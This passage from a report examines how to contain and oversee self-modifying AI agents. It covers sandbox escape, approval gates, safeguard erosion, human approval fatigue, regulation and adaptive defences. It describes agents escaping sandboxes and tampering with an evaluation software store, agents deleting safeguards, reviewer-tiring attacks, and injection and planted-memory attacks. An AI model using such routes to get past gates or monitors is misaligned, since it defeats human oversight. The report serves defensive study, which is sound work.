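Suppose the builders find and fix 95% of flaws and the agent finds half of the rest. The agent's chance of escape is about 5% if the barrier starts with 2 flaws, but more than 99% if it starts with 200. Making the barrier smaller can therefore matter more than being better at finding flaws, and a verified kernel is the most extreme example of this approach.

The chances are not really independent. If the builders search with the same model that will run inside, they will tend to find the same flaws it would, and can fix them first. Self-modification weakens this advantage, because the agent may become better at finding flaws after the builders have finished searching. The builders would have to search again with each improved version before letting it run.

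### When AI writes the barrier

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has growing power over the systems that run there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine.

An AI company's systems can therefore modify themselves even if no single model modifies itself. One model may write part of a sandbox or a training program, and engineers then use that code to build the next model, which works on the same code. If engineers approve each change, this is not self-modification under Lin and colleagues' definition. But an engineer who approves thousands of lines after a quick look adds little protection.

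Tools for checking software can also carry an attack. a16z's *Et tu agent did you install the backdoor* describes how an attacker put malicious code into nearly every version of Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for flaws. Companies then ran that code as part of their security checks. In the July incident, agents replaced a trusted component in a store of software that OpenAI's evaluations used. OpenAI found no sign that any other run had used the altered copy.

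Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable file that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Thompson used this to hide a back door:

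1. He changed a compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret way to log in. The password program's source looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source could see the change.
2. He added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated its own source, it would insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. He translated the altered source once, which gave him an altered executable.
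4. He restored the original source. When the altered executable translated this clean source, the new compiler still contained both changes.

Every later version could inherit the back door, and nobody could find it by reading source code. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write, however carefully they read it.

David A. Wheeler later developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from an independent source. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler, *A* its executable and *T* the second compiler. The checker translates the source with *T*, then translates it again with the result:

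A₁ = T(s)

A₂ = A₁(s)

*A₁* and *A* will usually be different files, because *T* generates different machine instructions. But if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, both behave the same way, so they should produce identical files when they translate the same source. If *A* was made by translating *s* with itself, and the process always gives the same result, *A₂* should match *A* exactly. A mismatch is a sign that something other than the source shaped *A*. *T* can have flaws, as long as it has no hidden change that affects this test. A match doesn't show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read the source.

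The closest AI parallel to Thompson's back door is in a model's weights. A model that helps write the training data or training code for its successor might pass on a tendency that nobody can see in that material or in the new weights. Unlike the back door, this could happen without anyone intending it.

The comparison is weaker for ordinary code that an AI writes, because that code is source code. A back door in a sandbox would have to appear in the text, where people, other models and automatic tools can look for it. A cleverly written one might still look like an honest mistake.

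Wheeler's exact test does not work in either case. A compiler has a single source file to translate, while two models asked to write a sandbox will produce different programs that may both be correct. Retraining a large model with another model's help would be expensive and would not give identical weights. His idea of using an independent second tool is still useful. A company could have one developer's model write the barrier and another developer's model search it for flaws. This would be safer than using copies of one model for both jobs, but models that have learned from much of the same text may miss the same flaws.

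### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test the disagreement by running the same agent inside an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a small purpose-built one and a verified kernel, each with and without shared services. They would repeat the test with each new generation of models and let some agents keep learning between attempts. If escapes from the strongest barriers stayed rare as the agents improved, the systems researchers would be right that sound construction is enough. If escapes became more common with each generation, even well-built barriers would only delay escape.

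The results would also need a common scale. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, discusses a scheme from March 2026 that scores seven layers of a sandbox. A layer scores 0 for strength if nothing enforces the rule, 1 if the agent can ignore it, and 3 if the operating system's kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once in force. Researchers could then check whether stronger barriers fail less often.

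They would need a great many attempts. By the formula used earlier for replay, a thousand independent runs without an escape would show, at 95% confidence, only that the escape rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, there would be about 420 escapes in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Showing that the expected number of escapes in that many runs is below one would take about 420,000 runs without an escape. Runs by agents that share notes would not count as independent, and runs in which the agent never tried to escape would provide little evidence about the barrier. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* urges companies to check that their systems stop attempted violations.

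Outsiders would have to see the failures as well as the successes. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the public knew too little to verify the companies' accounts fully. METR and Redwood Research later had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Researchers who repeat this kind of test will also need a safe place to run it, preferably machines with no connection to any other network.

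## Can control over changes keep up with a system that changes itself?

Engineers test a barrier against the agents they have, but a self-modifying agent may be different by next week. Companies already manage software changes through a routine called change control. They treat every change as a release: someone proposes it, testers try it, a responsible person approves and signs it, the machines install it, and the company keeps the old version. The routine doesn't require a human to write the change, so a company could use it for an agent's changes to itself.

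### Three changes treated as releases

Suppose that in one day the office assistant writes a tool to add up invoices, saves a note that one supplier's invoices need no second check, and trains overnight on its own past replies.

| Step | The invoice tool | The note | The overnight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A reviewer can read every line | The assistant saves many notes a day, and few look like changes | The proposal is a file of billions of numbers |
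| Test | Testers run it on sample invoices and watch which files it opens | Its effect depends on which later task brings it up | Any behaviour may have shifted, so every test has to run again |
| Approve | A programmer can judge it | Only someone in finance knows whether it is true | The approver has only the test scores to go on |
| Sign | One signature covers the file | Each new note needs another signature | One signature covers the file |
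| Deploy | A few employees can try it first | It can affect the very next task | It affects every task at once |
| Keep the old version | The company deletes the tool | Deleting the note leaves whatever followed from it | The company restores the old file and loses later learning |

Signing and storing files is still easy when the files are model weights, but testing and approving changes is harder because someone has to know what each change will do.

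### What a test before each change can catch

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built an approval gate that tests the rules an agent writes for itself. After a failure, the agent writes a new rule, and software that the agent cannot edit replays up to three saved sessions that went wrong and up to two that went well. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the rule becomes permanent only if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and lowers no score by 0.05 or more in any session.

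Across 16 runs, the gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 had fixed the problem that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. An agent that kept every rule that fixed its latest problem would have kept all 211. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that success on one task is evidence that a change is useful but does not authorize its wider use.

Two successful sessions cover only a small part of what an agent does well. If the gate has no suitable session to replay, it monitors the next three sessions instead, but these cannot reveal damage to abilities the agent doesn't use in them. Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate.

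Stricter gates also reject good changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of harmful changes that agents saved, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. A change's test results agreed with its results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Refusing a change can also do harm. If the company revises its expenses policy and the gate blocks the assistant's update, the assistant will keep applying the old policy.

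### Small losses that add up

An approval gate can miss slow drift even if it has an alarm for large losses. Suppose each change weakens a safeguard by 4%, and an alarm sounds if any single change weakens it by 5%. After ten changes the safeguard retains:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

It has lost about a third of its strength without setting off the alarm. If the gate had compared each version with the original, the alarm would have sounded at the second change, when the total loss reached 7.8%.

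A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to measure. Suppose the safeguard blocks 90% of test attacks at first, and each change lowers that rate by 4% of its current value. Testers would need about 1,250 attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first loss at the usual 5% significance level. After ten changes, the safeguard blocks only about 60%, and testers would need roughly 30 attacks on each version to detect the difference from the baseline.

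The original version becomes a poorer standard for comparison as the agent takes on work the original could not do. Testers can supplement it with scores for every version, which also show when a decline began. Tayebati and colleagues re-test all active rules together on every earlier case, because rules that passed separately may do damage when combined.

Safety does not always decline so evenly in practice. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, researchers tested agents after every 20 rounds of learning from harmless tasks. The success rate of attacks jumped early, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 rounds, safety kept falling. A check on each change might catch the early jump.

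### Safeguards that cover for each other

Even a comparison with the original can miss the loss of a safeguard when safeguards overlap. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent notes containing login details, which in some tasks included another user's working password. Four written safeguards were meant to stop the agent from using that password. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the safeguards were each enough on their own, so deleting just one of those two had almost no detectable effect.

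The researchers ran 411 series of changes. In most of them, they proposed deleting one safeguard at a time to see which gates would allow it. One gate checked every trap task in its test for new harm and still accepted three deletions in a row. After those deletions, the agent misused passwords in only 2.5% of runs. With the same instructions, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused passwords in 57.5% of runs. A company that switched its assistant to a cheaper model could discover the loss of safeguards only after the switch.

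Larger tests sometimes left agents less protected. In the password tests, a gate that accepted any improvement in the score let through 48% of the proposed deletions of safeguards, many of them by luck. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement let through 4%. But some safeguards do hinder an agent's work, so deleting them improves its score, and a larger test is more likely to detect that improvement. In a second set of tests, where agents deleted old files, one safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points. Significance tests with 20 tasks kept all six agents protected, while tests with 40 tasks left all six unprotected.

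So and colleagues found two remedies. One is to put the safety instructions where the agent cannot edit them, but someone must know which instructions matter for safety. The other is to remove each safeguard in turn during testing and accept a change only if the remaining safeguards are still enough. No agent lost its protection under this rule, but it reduced task success by 35 percentage points where safeguards were burdensome. It also missed wording changes that weakened a safeguard without deleting it. The experiments show how gates fail under pressure, but they don't measure how often agents delete safeguards in normal use.

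### How far back to go

When a bad weight update gets through, the company can restore a saved copy of the model, and copies are cheap to store. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, so a year of nightly copies would fill about 20 terabytes.

Choosing the right copy is harder. With 365 copies, testers can try the middle one, discard half the range, and repeat. They need at most nine tests to find the night when a fault appeared, if the test reveals the fault and every later copy has it. But a copy containing a planted instruction that takes effect only when a certain supplier's name comes up may pass the test every time. The administrators then have to choose between an older copy, which is more likely to be clean, and a newer one that retains more of what the assistant has learned.

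Operators who restore an old copy of the model can recover some of what it has learned since that copy was made if they have also kept the training material. They remove the suspect items and train the old model on the rest. The result is a new model, so it has to go through testing and approval like any other release. Restoring an old copy may also bring back a flaw that a later update had fixed, and it can't reverse a payment that the assistant has already sent.

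Notes and tools are ordinary files, so the version control software that programmers have long used could record and reverse changes to them. Yet Lin and colleagues found that neither OpenClaw nor Hermes provides version control for what the agent has learned.

### How much human approval is worth

An approval gate like OpenClaw's depends on a person's decision. Claude Code normally asked programmers for approval before running commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These high rates don't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless.

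Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the approval requests with this check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by clicking "approve".

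People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who judged actions as they came up approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action, although only 16 people wrote rules.

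Approval requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a person who approves a routine-looking setup script approves whatever code is inside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

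*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, which a guard can waste by asking about harmless actions. The same limit applies to self-modification. If the office assistant proposes 30 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to understand, reviewing them takes five hours. Control can always keep up if the assistant has to wait for an answer, but then the assistant learns only as fast as people can review its changes.

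None of these studies asked people to approve an agent's changes to itself. In the closest evidence, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of individual commands. A lasting change is more like a plan than a command, so reviewers might make better decisions if a company collected a week's changes into one release. Software outside the agent would need to list the differences for the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

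The same document notes that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works less well for a lasting change, because the change may have no visible effect for weeks.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. In earlier tests, Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

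### Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators of medical devices already deal with products that change after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan with the device, and in December 2024 it issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

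The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release each new version only if it misses no more tumours than the last. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those engineers make.

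The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. The provider, usually the developer, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into use. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into what such a system learns from.

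These duties do not apply yet. The rules for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

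A plan works when its writer can name the kind of change and a test for it in advance. Weight updates can meet this condition even though people can't read them. Tumour-detection software, for example, does the same job after retraining, so the same test still applies. A tool that the agent writes for itself may not meet the condition, even though anyone can read it, because it can give the agent a job that nobody planned for. Other changes that fall outside a plan include those that give the agent access to new data, alter the test or the approval gate, or are safe alone but harmful in combination.

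Suppose the office assistant teaches itself to sort job applications. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs, or by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The employer might therefore face those duties because of a change none of its staff decided to make. How regulators would treat such a case is unclear.

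### Defences that change too

Slowing an agent's changes does not slow its attackers. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* that defences should adapt too, because those written by hand fall behind. Their system, HARD, keeps the agent's model fixed and changes two protections around it: a written security policy that the model reads, and a gate that blocks commands matching certain patterns.

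HARD attacks the agent and collects cases where the defence fails. A language model classifies each failure as needing either a better policy or a new blocking rule. The same model, given different instructions, then writes the changes. The researchers repeated this for several rounds and tested the result on attacks not used in those rounds. The paper's main table and text give different attack success rates, so both appear here.

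| Attack | No added defence | Best handwritten defence | HARD (paper's table) | HARD (paper's text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 36.1% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Instruction planted in outside material | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Planted memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Compromised skill | 60.5% | 39.5% | 7.4% | 10.2% |

HARD did clearly better on either set of figures. Its lead was much smaller against an attacker who rewrote a harmful request after each failure. That attacker succeeded 26.5% of the time against HARD and 30.1% against the best handwritten defence.

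An adapting defence can also make the agent worse at its legitimate work. When GPT-5.5 wrote the changes, attacks using planted memories succeeded in 20.3% of cases instead of 63.9%, but the agent's score for completing users' legitimate tasks during those attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. It still completed 94.9% of tasks when no attack was under way, so testing it only on ordinary work would not have revealed the problem.

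HARD's two protections carry different risks. The gate keeps its old blocking rules and only adds new ones, so an update cannot reopen a route the gate had closed. The policy writer rewrites the whole policy at each update and may merge or drop old rules, which could cause the hidden losses that So and colleagues describe. But changing the policy stopped more harmful requests, which succeeded 16.9% of the time when HARD could change only the policy and 53.0% when it could change only the gate.

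Ruan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter the defence directly. But if the defence learned from real attacks, attackers would supply some of the examples it learned from. An attacker could send harmful messages that closely resemble a supplier's invoices until the defence began to block the real ones. A company could install new blocking rules immediately and withdraw any that stop legitimate work, much as antivirus companies do, but test each rewritten policy against a fixed baseline before releasing it.
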